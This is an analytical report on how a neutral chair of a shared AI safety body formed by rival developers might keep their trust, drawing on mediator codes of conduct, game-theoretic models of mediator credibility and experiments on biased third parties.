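# Neutral chairs of shared AI safety bodies and how they keep the trust of rival developers

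## What a neutral chair does and what neutrality means

A neutral chair runs the meetings of a body whose members are rivals, and is useful only while each member believes the chair is not working for another. Diplomats and some industries have long relied on such people, and the AI industry may soon need one. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). All three are frontier developers, companies that build the most capable general AI models. They hope to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Their working group has considered several well-known figures for chief executive, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI,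 Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The last two reports rely on unnamed sources. Whoever runs such a body will at some point do something that one of the three companies opposes, and will then need all three to keep listening.

### What a chair can do

A chair runs a body's meetings and procedure, and may also propose texts, declare consensus or issue rulings. A mediator, or broker, is a third party who helps others reach agreement but has no power to impose one. The same person often does both jobs. Blavoukos and Bourantonis, who study multilateral negotiations, count as chairs both third parties with no direct stake and negotiating parties elected or appointed to the office. They put control of procedure first. Depending on the body, the chair may also manage the agenda, broker deals and represent the body to outsiders.

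The United Nations' *The Chair's Activities in Guiding the Work of a Committee* lists four techniques for committee chairs. The chair can allow something to happen, help it happen, cause it indirectly, or do it personally. The further down the list a chair goes, the harder it is to tell an unhappy member that the committee was responsible for the result.

Giving the floor mostly means permitting delegates to speak, and a delegate who waits too long for a turn complains only briefly. Setting the agenda matters more, since an item that never comes up cannot pass, but the loss is hard to see and the member who suffers it can seldom prove that the chair intended it. Drafting exposes the chair to more criticism, because a chair's text (a draft agreement that the chair writes on its own responsibility) shows all members which of their demands the chair left out.

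A chair can take away a member's veto by declaring consensus over that member's objection. At the annual UN climate conferences, known as COPs, the president announces an item, looks around the hall for objections and, hearing none, bangs the gavel. In recent years, serious objections from one or two of the nearly 200 countries have rarely held up adoption, according to The Global Observatory's *Chaos at COP* (2025). *Unanimity or standing aside* (2023) reports that presiding officers there use their own discretion to decide when consensus exists, with little guidance. The chair of a body with three members has much less room to do this, because one objector is a third of the membership.

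Rulings and published findings cause the most resentment because they identify a loser. A member can usually appeal against a ruling inside the body, but nobody can take back a published finding once customers, regulators and investors have read it. Companies that sell similar products have more reason to object, since a finding against one may send its customers to the others. A contested action is any step that at least one member opposes, whether it is a ruling, a draft text, a published finding or a declared consensus.

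Members put up with all this because they need it. Tallberg's *Formal leadership* (2009) argues that states empower chairs to solve problems that arise when they bargain without a leader, and that the same powers let chairs favour the outcomes they prefer. If he is right, it is no surprise that states struggle over the right to appoint a chair, as he notes in *Conclusion* (2009). *Presiding Officers*, a chapter on global negotiations, opens with a remark by Veit Koester, who chaired the talks on the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, that the role can range from spiritual adviser for weeping delegates, through manipulator, to dictator.

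### Four words that people mix up

People who say they want a "neutral" chair may mean any of several things:

- *Neutrality* is having no stake in which party or outcome prevails.
- *Impartiality* is treating the parties even-handedly, whatever one's own views on the substance.
- *Independence* is not depending on any party for appointment, pay, information or future work.
- *Credibility* is the degree to which a party acts on what the chair says when it cannot check the statement itself.

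Neutrality is harder to establish than impartiality or independence because it concerns what the chair wants. Members can judge impartiality by watching the chair's conduct, and independence by reading contracts and budgets. Even the chair may not know whether they are neutral. CIArb, a professional body for arbitrators and mediators, acknowledges in a discussion of neutrality that mediators can let bias affect their position without being aware of it.

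Credibility depends on the listener as much as on the chair. One member may act on the chair's word while its rival does not, and a chair can have the other three qualities and still lack credibility. American legal guidance for mediators shows what credibility demands. On 15 October 2025 the American Bar Association issued Opinion 518, on misleading statements by lawyers who mediate. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Avoiding Misleading Mediator Communications*, the opinion sharpened the expectation that mediators be more accurate and candid than advocates. *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518*, an article from the New York State Bar Association, explains why. Advocates may exaggerate a little in bargaining ("puffing") because everyone discounts it, but parties expect a frank assessment from a mediator and rely on what they hear, so mediators do not have the same licence.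 A chair who tells one developer that another has agreed to something is in the same position as a mediator.

### What the written codes require

Two codes set out in detail how a mediator should behave. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) is for people who mediate conflicts between and within states. The American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution's *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) cover mediation of every kind and remain current. The Pennsylvania Bar Association decided in May 2025 to urge its members to follow them, as its *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2025) records. The Model Standards lack the force of law unless a court or regulator adopts them. In them, "shall" marks a duty, and "should" marks a practice from which a mediator may depart only for very strong reasons. Both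 codes are written for mediators, who do not impose decisions, so they only partly fit a chair who has the power to make rulings.

Consent comes first in both. The United Nations warns that parties are unlikely to negotiate in good faith without it. Parties may give consent gradually and can later withdraw it, so the mediator should check from time to time whether enough remains. Under the Model Standards, the parties' free choice includes choosing the mediator, shaping the process and leaving it. A mediator must not undermine that choice for a higher settlement rate, ego or larger fees, or because of outside pressure. Chairs face similar temptations. The Global Observatory points out that a COP president almost always represents the host country, and so has a motive to secure an agreement for the prestige.

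The American text is much stricter on disclosure. A mediator must make a reasonable inquiry into possible conflicts of interest, past or present, personal or professional, and must disclose them as soon as practicable, including any that emerge during the mediation. The mediator may then continue if all parties agree, but must withdraw, even if every party objects, when people might reasonably view the conflict as undermining the integrity of the mediation. The United Nations Guidance has no comparable procedure. Under it, a mediator should have no material interest in the outcome, should tell the parties which laws and norms guide the work, and should refuse outside support that comes with conditions affecting impartiality.

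Both codes expect mediators to be seen to treat the parties equally. American mediators must avoid conduct that gives even the appearance of partiality. UN mediators should run a balanced process and seek to show that it is balanced. They should be able to talk with everyone who matters to the conflict, with the knowledge of the other negotiating parties. They should criticise parties in public as little as possible while speaking frankly in private, and stay out of punitive measures that others take against a party. Private contact is normal in mediation, both in a caucus (a private meeting between the mediator and one party) and in shuttle mediation, where the mediator carries messages between parties who do not meet. Under the Model Standards, a mediator must not pass on what someone discloses in a private session without that person's consent.

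The UN text states that impartiality "is not synonymous with neutrality". UN mediators typically have a mandate to uphold certain universal principles, and may have to tell the parties so. They cannot, for example, endorse a peace agreement that grants amnesty for genocide or war crimes. Such a mediator cares about the outcome but can still be even-handed, even towards a warlord who wants an amnesty, because the limit applies to every party and everyone can know of it at the start. *Promoting Professionalism*, a chapter on the norms of peace mediation, states that neutrality and impartiality have never existed as absolutes in the field.

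The codes also differ on when a mediator should leave. An American mediator who cannot be impartial must withdraw, while the UN advises handing over to someone else. The UN also wants mediators to keep the option of pausing or quitting if the parties are talking in bad faith, the emerging deal conflicts with international law, or outsiders are manipulating the process. It treats quitting as a sensitive political decision, since a faltering process may still be better than none. A chair deciding whether to resign after a contested action faces a similar choice, and resigning can look like an admission of fault.

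### Three hard cases

If all the members pay the chair in equal shares, her pay gives her no reason to prefer one to another, so she can be neutral between them. She is still not independent, because she depends on all of them together. If three members each provide a third of the budget, any one of them can threaten to withdraw its share. The rule for renewing her contract may matter more than the size of the shares. If renewal needs every member's vote, she has reason to fear whichever member takes offence most easily. If it needs only a majority, a member that is often outvoted has reason to expect little from her.

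Under the Model Standards, a mediator may accept unequal payments from the parties if they do not impair impartiality, but should not agree to a fee that depends on the result. A chair who received a bonus for each standard adopted would fail that test even if all the members paid the bonus equally. A chair funded in equal shares is still better placed than an auditor who answers to one client. Signers of the White House's AI accord agreed to put that auditing arrangement in place by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Equal shares do not help companies outside the body, however. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose proposal lies behind the planned AI body, expects most of the money to come from industry, and the head of the Canadian developer Cohere has already accused the dominant American labs of forming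 a "cartel", as The Straits Times reported.

A chair who used to work for one member raises a different worry. If she still holds shares in her old employer she has a material interest, and under the UN text she should not be there. If she has sold them, what remains is a set of friendships, some habits of thought and perhaps the hope of going back. None of that proves partiality. The American rules deal with it by disclosure and agreement, and I think the agreement matters more than the disclosure — 

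since rivals who accepted her with the tie in full view will find it harder to use it against her later. Her next job counts as well. After a mediation ends, the mediator must not form a new relationship with a participant that would raise questions about the integrity of what went before.

The difference between neutrality, impartiality and independence is clearest in a chair who has strong public views but applies the rules evenly. Suppose she has argued in print for slower releases of new models. She is not neutral about the outcome, but she may well be impartial and independent, and the UN's distinction allows for that. The American text is stricter, because involvement with the subject matter of a dispute can count as a conflict of interest, though her articles have already disclosed much of that involvement. How far members believe her will probably depend on the question. When a rule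 leaves no room for judgement, they can see that she applies it evenly. But if she has to decide whether an incident was "serious", her opinions and the evidence may point the same way, and no one can tell which of them determined her answer. A threshold that the members fixed before the incident would help her more than any assurance she could give after it.

### Developers A, B and C

In an invented case that combines these difficulties, developers A, B and C share a safety body with an outside chair, whom they pay in equal shares. A plans to release a new model within weeks, while C's next release is most of a year away. B then reports a safety incident of its own to the chair, who investigates and publishes a finding that B's safeguards were inadequate. She asks all three developers to hold their next release until the body has reviewed the matter, but she cannot enforce the request.

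B can check the finding against what it knows happened on its own premises, but it cannot check the chair's motive. It has reason to wonder whether she would have published if the incident had been at A, and whether A or C pressed her to. If the finding draws on things that B told her in private, B will also feel that its candour harmed it, and may report less next time. B can draw some arguments from the mediators' codes. The chair has criticised a party in public, which a UN mediator should avoid as far as possible. If she had been acting as a mediator between the three, she has also moved from helping to judging, and under the Model Standards she would have needed the parties' consent to take on the second role. She would have to answer that the members gave her the power to publish when they set up the body, and that B knew this.

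A has a different complaint. The request applies equally to all three developers, but A bears nearly all of the immediate burden even though it did nothing wrong. A may suspect that the chair included everyone to spare B the embarrassment of stopping alone, or that she already wanted a slowdown and took this chance to ask for one. It may also fear that B will use the pause to catch up.

C loses almost nothing by agreeing, and its support will do little to help the chair win over A. C has suspicions too. It has seen only the published finding, and might wonder whether B persuaded the chair to soften the finding's language, or why a fault at B should require A and C to pause unless she knows something about A that she has left out. C can also see that it may be the subject of the next published finding.

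Even if all three accept the finding, the pause can fail. A will hold its release only if it expects B and C to hold theirs, and it cannot see what they are doing internally. If the chair tells A that B and C have both agreed, A has to decide how much to trust that report, knowing that the chair would like A to pause.

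## Formal models of when rivals can believe a go-between

When the chair tells developer A that B and C have agreed to pause, her statement is what economists call cheap talk. It doesn't directly change anyone's payoff, and it matters only if A believes it and acts differently. Kydd (2003) points out in *Which Side Are You On?* that cheap talk works well between two people arranging where to meet, since neither gains by misleading the other. It works badly when the speaker wants the listener to do the same thing whatever the facts are. A chair who wants agreement no matter what would tell A that its rivals had agreed whether or not they had, so A learns nothing from hearing it.

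Sending a message through a third party does not remove the incentive to bluff. A company that wants its rival to think it will never back down has a reason to say so, whether or not it is true. If the rival believes the mediator, and the mediator believes the company, then the company has the same reason to bluff to the mediator. Kydd assumes that the mediator has found something out, without explaining how, and asks when the parties will believe her.

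### Kydd's case for a biased mediator

In Kydd's model two players divide something worth 1. Player 1 holds 0.6 of it and would rather keep that than fight. Player 2 holds 0.4 and might prefer a fight, depending on what fighting would cost it, which only player 2 knows. With the values that Kydd uses in his illustrations, the game runs as follows:

1. Chance sets player 2's cost of fighting somewhere between 0 and 0.4, every value being equally likely. Player 2 would win a fight with probability 0.6, so if its cost is below 0.2 it would sooner fight than live with 0.4.
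2. The mediator gets a hint about whether that cost is high or low. The hint is right six times in ten.
3. The mediator tells player 1 what the hint was, truthfully or not.
4. Player 1 makes one offer, and player 2 accepts it or fights.

Kydd's formulas then give player 1 a best offer of 0.55 when it has no information it can trust. If it believes player 2's cost is probably high, it suspects a bluff and offers only 0.50. If it believes the cost is probably low, it offers about 0.58.

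Suppose the hint was "high cost". If the mediator reports this honestly, player 1 makes the smaller offer and the risk of a fight is 20%. If she instead reports "low cost", player 1 offers more and the risk falls to about 3%. A mediator who cares only about avoiding a fight will therefore lie. Player 1 can work this out, so it ignores a report of "low cost" even when it is true.

A mediator who also wants player 1 to do well dislikes seeing it give away more than it must, and this can outweigh her concern about the extra risk of a fight. Kydd measures her bias by the weight she puts on player 1's share, where player 1's own weight is 1. If she loses as much from a fight as player 1 does, then by his formulas she is honest only when that weight is between about 0.78 and 1.38. Below that range she exaggerates the danger to get a deal, and above it she hides a real danger to save player 1 a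 concession. Both limits fall in proportion to her loss from a fight, so if she loses a third as much, a weight between 0.26 and 0.46 is enough. She needs bias because she is eager for a settlement, so a chair who can accept failure needs less of it.

Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, had an envoy truthfully warn Argentina's ruler, Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied that it would not. Haig later admitted that his sympathies were with Britain. In 1999 Russians were telling the Serbian leader Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. The Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Serbia could believe Russia because Russia was a friend. But NATO had by then bombed Serbia for three months, and Kydd cites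 a rival account in which Russia was no longer on Milosevic's side and the invasion threat mattered little. The two cases illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence that it decided either outcome.

His model also suggests why good mediators are rare. Player 1 needs a mediator who is on its side but knows a great deal about player 2. People usually acquire such knowledge through long association, which tends to make them sympathetic to player 2. Haig's closeness to the British helped him judge their resolve better than most, but it also made him useless to the Argentines. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) study a leader similarly choosing between a politically aligned adviser and a better-informed but more biased one. They find that the leader may do best to drop the aligned adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful.

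The case for biased advice is older than Kydd's model. Calvert, in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), showed that a rational decision maker with imperfect advisers should sometimes prefer sources that lean one way. Myers, in *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998), applied the idea to foreign policy, reasoning that advice against an adviser's known leaning is a strong warning. Suppose a chair who favours pauses always recommends one when it is right, and does so three times in four when it is wrong. If the odds were even beforehand, her recommendation raises the chance that a pause is right only to 4/7. If she says there is no need to pause, a pause is certainly wrong, because she never says this when one is right.

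As Kydd notes, Calvert's advisers have no aims of their own, and they give recommendations with fixed probabilities. In Kydd's model the mediator chooses what to say, and bias matters because it gives her a reason to be honest. Calvert's reasoning implies that A should believe a chair known to support pauses when she says that no pause is necessary. On Kydd's reasoning, A should believe a chair who asks it to pause if she would strongly dislike A pausing unnecessarily.

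### The developers' choice in numbers

An example invented for this report applies this to two developers, A and B. Each can hold its next release or race to get it out. The table gives the value of each outcome to both developers and to two possible chairs.

| Outcome | A | B | Chair who always wants a hold | Chair who fears a one-sided hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| A races, B holds | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
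| A holds, B races | 0 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold. Holding is worth 4q to A, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), which is 2 + q. A holds only if 4q is at least 2 + q, so q must be 2/3 or more. If q is 1/2, holding is worth 2 and racing is worth 2.5, so A races, although both would be better off if both held.

B cannot fix this by promising to hold, because it would make that promise even if it planned to race. B gains when A holds, whatever B does (4 instead of 0 if B holds, 3 instead of 2 if B races). A needs to hear from someone else, so suppose the chair has visited B and knows what B will do.

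A chair who always wants a hold gains 1 whenever A holds, whatever B does. If A believed her, she would say "B will hold" every time. A therefore ignores her, keeps its estimate that B will hold at 1/2, and races. A loses by this, because an honest report would let it hold when B holds and race when B races, which is worth 3 on average. A does not need her to be completely honest. If she vouched falsely for B in no more than half of the cases where B meant to race, her word would still raise A's estimate to at least 2/3. But once A acts on her word, she gains by lying in the other cases too, and A has to expect that.

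A chair who shares A's payoffs wants A to hold if B is going to hold, because 4 is more than 3, and to race if B is going to race, because 2 is more than 0. She has no reason to mislead A in either case, so A can believe her.

The chair cannot reassure B in the same way. Suppose B is as unsure about A as A was about B. The chair still has A's payoffs, which is why A believes her, but A does better when B holds, whatever A does. She would therefore tell B that A will hold even if she knew that A was about to race, so B ignores her.

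Honesty alone does not get A to hold either. If the chair reads B correctly only 60% of the time, an honest "B will hold" raises A's estimate to 60%, which is still too low. With a third developer, C, A needs more confidence in each rival. If A is safe only when both B and C hold, and they decide independently, A must think each is about 82% likely to hold. A chair who wants all three companies to pause therefore needs good access to each of them as well as the right motives.

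### A chair whom both sides can believe

Kydd reached a different conclusion when he studied trust instead of resolve. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005), a draft of his 2006 article *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, models two players who would each like to cooperate with a trustworthy partner but fear that the other will exploit them. The developers' payoffs fit this game. If both holding is worth 1 and both racing is worth 0, his formula for when a player cooperates gives the same threshold of 2/3.

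The mediator in this model has some information about each player's past conduct and speaks to each in private. Kydd proves that in a single round she can be honest with both only if she would rather see both refuse to cooperate than see either exploit the other. He calls such a mediator "exploitation averse", and the chair in the last column of the table is an example. If B means to race, she prefers that A race too, because she gets 0 rather than −2, and so she warns A. If B means to hold, she wants A to hold, because she gets 3 rather than −2. The same reasoning applies when she talks to B about A.

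A mediator who cares only about cooperation is not credible. Her information is never certain, so vouching for a doubtful player always adds some chance that both players will cooperate. If she does not mind what happens when she is wrong, she will vouch for everyone. A mediator biased towards player 1 can tell player 1 the truth about player 2, but player 2 has no reason to listen to her. This last result agrees with the 2003 model.

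Kydd attributes the difference between his two results to the preferences he allowed the mediator to have. In the 2003 model, she either ranked the possible settlements as one party did or did not care which one the parties chose. In the later model, she may prefer a settlement in the middle, which Kydd describes as being in a sense biased towards both sides, because she shares each party's wish not to be exploited. Her task also changes from persuading one side to give something up to reassuring both. Even a mediator who prefers the middle can't be believed if she fears conflict too much, because she will then say anything to prevent it.

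George Mitchell, who chaired the Northern Ireland talks, recalled assuring the parties that his only interest was to be helpful. Kydd observes that this would have made him less believable if they had taken it to mean that he wanted a settlement and had no view on its content. A new chair of an AI body might do better to introduce herself by saying that she would rather have no pause than a pause that only one company observes.

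Other theorists reach conclusions that seem to contradict Kydd's, largely because they define bias differently. *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (Rauchhaus 2006) finds that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. Rauchhaus's impartial mediator prefers an outcome somewhere between the two settlements under consideration. If A wants a one-month pause and B wants six months, a chair who thinks three months is about right counts as impartial. The unbiased mediator in Kydd's 2003 model would not care whether the pause lasted one month or six. According to Fey and Ramsay, an impartial mediator can be truthful in Rauchhaus's model only for certain prior beliefs and preferences. Smith and Stam, in a model that Kydd discusses, find that biased mediators are not believed about the parties' power, but they never consider one who both favours a side and finds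 war costly. Kydd reports that in all three models a mediator who only wants to prevent war will not be effective, and for a chair this shared finding deserves more weight than any one model's conclusion about bias.

These models mostly assume that the parties know what the mediator wants. Rauchhaus suggests that later work might drop this assumption, which matters a great deal for a chair who has taken a contested action. When the chair in the invented case publishes a finding against B, B may come to believe that she favours A. It will then stop believing her when she vouches for A, but it would still have reason to listen if she warned that A was about to race, because that warning would go against her supposed sympathies. A and B can draw different conclusions from the same finding, so she can lose credibility with one and keep it with the other.

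*Which Side Are You On?* assumes the mediator is already in place, so it does not address whether B would accept such a chair. *Biased Mediation* lets the parties choose, and finds that when they are hiding a lot from each other, they will accept a biased mediator if the bias is not too great. Once accepted, she can be as effective as an unbiased one.

### When a lie can cost the chair her influence

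A chair who will need the members' trust next year has a reason for honesty that does not depend on her sympathies. Suppose that a lie today gains her g. The members find it out with probability p, and then never believe her again. Being believed is worth V to her in each period, and she values each period at a fraction δ of the one before. The future she puts at risk is worth δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on, which adds up to δV/(1 − δ). Honesty therefore pays if

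g ≤ p · δV/(1 − δ).

If g = 3, V = 1 and δ = 0.9, the future is worth 9 to her. If the members would discover the lie half of the time, she would lose 4.5 on average, more than the 3 she would gain, so she is better off being honest. If they would discover it one time in five, she would lose only 1.8 on average, so she will lie. Honesty is the better choice for her when the detection rate is above one in three.

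Kydd's repeated game has a similar condition, but honest mediators can also be punished. The parties rehire the mediator unless she has vouched for someone who then defected, and because her information is imperfect, this can happen even when she is honest. Suppose it happens to an honest chair in one period out of ten. The value of her future in the post then falls from 9 to about 4.7, since she may not be there to enjoy it. If lying raises her chance of dismissal by 50 percentage points, she loses about 2.4 on average by lying, which is less than the 3 she gains, so a rule meant to punish lying makes it worthwhile. Members who dismiss a chair whenever her assurances turn out wrong, without asking whether she had good grounds for them, may end up with chairs who are less honest.

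The same rule rewards excessive caution. In Kydd's game, a mediator who tells each party that the other is untrustworthy is certain to keep her job, because nobody can catch her vouching for a cheat. The reward for successful cooperation discourages this, since she gives it up by warning everyone. A chair of a safety body who never vouched for anyone would likewise avoid blame but would be of little use.

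Reputation can offset only a limited amount of bias. If the mediator gains more when her favourite exploits the other side than when both cooperate, her incentive to lie grows until no future reward outweighs it. Mediators also differ in how much the future matters to them. Kydd contrasts the private judges at medieval fairs, who dealt with many merchants over many years, with President Clinton at Camp David in 2000. Clinton stood to gain enormously from a settlement (a high g) and had little prospect of another chance like it (a low δ). A chair in the last months of a non-renewable term is in a similar position, and her assurances are less credible then than at the start.

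Members can do more about p, the chance that a lie is exposed, than about the chair's character. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, argue that mediators from democracies have more to lose from deception because the press there is more likely to expose it. An AI body could raise p by having members compare, once a pause is over, what the chair told each of them, though that would be awkward where she promised confidentiality. Even then, if the chair tells A that B will hold to the pause and B then races, A may never learn whether she lied or B changed its plans.

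A contested action can even make the chair more credible if it goes against what she is known to want. Suppose everyone knows that she wants pauses to succeed, and she announces that she cannot confirm that B is keeping to one. The pause collapses and several people are angry with her. But A has seen her give up an outcome she wanted rather than vouch for something she doubted, so it has better reason to believe her the next time she vouches.

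### Where the chair gets her information

In the models so far, the chair knows something about B beyond what B tells her. The argument changes if she doesn't. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, ask what a mediator can add when her only sources are the parties themselves.

In the model, two countries divide something worth 1. Country 1 makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing whether a war would cost country 2 0.1 or 0.5, which it thinks are equally likely. A cautious demand avoids war in either case. A demand that is larger by 0.4 works only if country 2's cost is 0.5, and otherwise leads to war. Country 1 gains 0.1 more on average from the larger demand, so it makes that demand and accepts a 50% risk of war.

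Country 2 could try to prevent this by saying whether its cost is high or low. But if country 1 believed it, a high-cost country 2 would claim a low cost and keep an extra 0.4. Adding a mediator does not change this. If she passes on what she hears and country 1 believes her, country 2 has the same reason to lie to her. If she keeps it secret, country 2 can safely tell her the truth, but country 1 learns nothing and makes the same risky demand.

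Fey and Ramsay prove that, in a wide class of bargaining games, two sides who are each free to reject a settlement can reach any outcome by talking directly that they could reach through a mediator. This holds whatever the mediator's preferences, however many trips she makes, and whether she speaks in public or in private. The two sides can also pick a proposal at random without her. Each names a random number between 0 and 1, they add the two, and the part after the decimal point selects the proposal. Neither can steer the result if the other has chosen at random.

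Their theorem has limits that matter for a safety body. It covers uncertainty about what a party wants or what a fight would cost it, in disputes where the parties' interests conflict directly. They say it does not hold for every game, and that a mediator can help when the parties have something to coordinate, as A and B do over their releases. The theorem also does not apply to a mediator who has information of her own. As an example, they cite Robert Gates's 1990 mission to India and Pakistan, in which he showed both governments American intelligence and war-game results about how a war would go.

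For the AI body, this means that a chair who can inspect developers is more useful than one who can only question them. If B tells a chair without inspection rights that a delay would ruin it, she can test the claim no better than A can, so relaying it adds little. If she can see B's release schedule or check whether a training run has stopped, she can tell A something that A cannot learn from B's own statements. Her motives still matter, since A must believe that she reports what she saw. But without a right to inspect, her goodwill alone cannot make B's claims credible to A in this kind of bargaining.

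### A mediator who holds some things back

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, find that private reports are much more useful to a mediator when the hidden fact is each side's strength. The mediator in their model has no information of her own, favours neither side and cannot enforce anything. She listens to each party in confidence and makes a proposal that reveals only part of what she heard.

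Some numbers, chosen to fit their model, show how this works. Suppose that each side is strong or weak with equal probability, and that a fight destroys a fifth of what they are dividing. Two equally matched sides would get 0.4 each from fighting. A strong side fighting a weak one would get 0.64, and the weak side 0.16. A strong side that knows nothing about its rival expects 0.52 from a fight, so it refuses an equal split. The mediator announces in advance that she will follow these rules:

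- If both sides report that they are weak, she proposes an equal split.
- If one reports that it is strong and the other that it is weak, she proposes 0.64 for the strong side about 69% of the time and an equal split otherwise.
- If both report that they are strong, she proposes an equal split about 43% of the time and otherwise quits, and they fight.

When the mediator proposes an equal split, a strong side cannot tell whether its rival is weak or strong. It can infer that the chance of a weak rival is 5/12. At those odds a fight is worth exactly 0.5 on average, so it has no reason to refuse. A weak side might win a bigger share by claiming to be strong, but it would risk facing a strong rival when the mediator quits. The rules make this risk just large enough to offset the possible gain. The chance of a fight is then one in seven, and even an arbitrator with the power to impose settlements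 could not make it lower.

Hörner and colleagues explain why they find confidential talks useful and Fey and Ramsay do not. In Fey and Ramsay's model, the secret is a party's own cost of war, which affects its rival only through what the party will accept. In Hörner and colleagues' model, the secret is the chance of winning, which directly affects what both sides would get from a fight. Developers' secrets differ in a similar way. How much a month's delay would hurt B matters mainly to B, but the quality of B's unreleased model also affects what A would lose by waiting. Confidential reports to a chair may therefore help more when developers are unsure of each other's capabilities than when they are unsure of each other's willingness to wait, though neither paper studies companies.

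The scheme depends on the mediator's willingness to walk away. In the example, she must quit 57% of the time when both sides report that they are strong, even though she could propose a split that both might accept. Kydd had objected to this kind of model in 2003, arguing that a mediator who wants to prevent conflict will not deliberately allow it once she knows enough to stop it. Hörner and colleagues concede that mediation may be no better than direct talks if the mediator cannot commit to quitting, but say that mediators and disputants do recognise the value of that commitment. The United Nations advises mediators to keep the option of quitting, which fits their view. A chair would find the commitment hard to keep if she received a bonus for each agreement or if a host country's prestige were at stake.

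Withholding information is also different from lying, because both sides know the mediator's rules from the start and she never says anything false. A member who later learns that something was withheld may still not see the difference. A safety body has a further difficulty, because its members keep competing whether or not they agree. Balzer and Schneider (2021), in *Managing a conflict*, study settlement talks after which the parties may end up in court and use what they learned. In the best design they find, what a party learns does not depend on what it reported, so it cannot shape its report to draw out secrets. For A, B and C, the market takes the place of the court, and A may learn something about B's next model even from a proposal the chair has worded carefully.

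## Experiments on biased third parties and unwelcome decisions

The formal models assume that rivals work out what a go-between wants and discount her words accordingly, but people in experiments seem to do this less than assumed. In *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017) had a third party with private information and a stake in the outcome send a public message to two players in conflict, who then chose how to act. Hawkish messages made hawkish choices more likely and dovish messages made them less likely. The players responded in much the same way whatever the third party stood to gain.

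If developers behaved like these players, A would listen even to a chair who always wants a hold, although in the model A ignores her. Companies have more reason than laboratory subjects to ask what a speaker gains, and they employ people to do so. Even so, a new chair may begin with more influence than her incentives justify, and could lose it once the members examine those incentives.

### Whether fair conduct makes up for known ties

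People who call a mediator biased may mean that she has ties to one side or that her proposals favour it. *General Alignment and Overt Support in Biased Mediation* (Wittmer, Carnevale and Walker, 1991) varied the two separately. Some participants had a mediator who benefited when they did well, and others had one who benefited when they did badly. The mediator then recommended an outcome that was favourable to the participant, even-handed or unfavourable.

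Participants mistrusted favourable recommendations from a mediator who was aligned against them, and found her less acceptable as a result. Wittmer and colleagues call this a "Trojan horse effect". It seems to conflict with Calvert's and Myers's argument that people should heed advice that goes against an adviser's leaning. But if a mediator who gains from a participant's losses recommends a deal that seems to suit that participant, she may know something about the deal that the participant does not.

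Carnevale and Choi, in *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes*, describe a later experiment by Carnevale and Sharon Arad, in which university students negotiated with help from a mediator that was really a computer program. The students thought even-handed proposals were the fairest, and the mediator's proposals mattered more to them than which side it was initially aligned with. An unfavourable proposal seemed fairer when they had expected the mediator to be on their side, an effect the experimenters call "cushioning". A mediator they had expected to side with their opponent became more acceptable after making a clearly even-handed proposal ("fairness pays").

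Together these results suggest that if member B believes the chair favours A, an even-handed proposal is more likely to help than a sudden generous offer to B. Such an offer may only make B look for a hidden drawback.

An even-handed proposal is easy to make in a laboratory, where the experimenter has fixed what each outcome is worth to each side. A, B and C might not agree on which proposals are even-handed. A pause that set each of them back equally would have to be much shorter for A than for C. The ties in these experiments were also weak compared with those of a chair who spent ten years at one of the companies. The students knew little about the mediator besides her proposals, so they could judge her almost entirely on those. Experienced executives would know her history and have heard what their colleagues think of her.

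Carnevale and Choi offer cases from outside the laboratory. The Soviet premier Aleksei Kosygin had stronger ties to India when he mediated between India and Pakistan in 1966. He took care to keep the press coverage balanced and even alternated which country's name came first. In an American labour dispute, a management negotiator accepted a pro-labour mediator because he thought the mediator could move a stubborn union negotiator. Carnevale and Choi chose these cases to support their argument, so the cases show that a mediator with known ties can succeed, but not how often.

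### How committed supporters judge a third party

Arad and Carnevale (1994), in *Partisanship Effects in Judgments of Fairness and Trust in Third Parties*, studied people with their own views on a real conflict, whereas the students who negotiated through the computer program had been assigned a side. The subjects, some pro-Israeli and some neutral, judged third-party proposals for resolving the conflict in Jerusalem. Each proposal was either pro-Israeli or even-handed, and the experimenters described the third party as pro-Israeli, pro-Palestinian, neutral or of unknown views. The study covered all 16 combinations of subject, proposal and third party.

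The neutral subjects judged the third party's trustworthiness by even-handedness. The pro-Israeli subjects judged it by how far the proposal favoured Israel, and they trusted a pro-Israeli third party whether or not the proposal was fair. Cushioning appeared here too, since they trusted a pro-Israeli who wrote an even-handed proposal more than a pro-Palestinian who wrote the same one. Arad and Carnevale conclude that even-handed conduct that impresses outsiders is likely to look biased to the disputants.

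This finding is worse news for a chair than the experiment with assigned roles. Executives are partisans in the sense that their pay and careers depend on one company. But they probably care less about a release date than many people care about Jerusalem, and a good enough deal can satisfy a commercial interest. They also have to keep working with the chair, while Arad and Carnevale's subjects only had to judge a proposal. Developers' reactions may therefore fall somewhere between the results of the two experiments. Still, a chair should not take praise from journalists or regulators as a sign that her members trust her, because outsiders and members may judge her by different standards.

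Partisans also judge a proposal by who they think wrote it. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002), Israeli Jews thought less of an actual Israeli peace plan if they believed that Palestinians had written it than if they knew it was Israel's own. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side. If A's staff draft a threshold for reporting incidents, B may dislike it for that reason alone.

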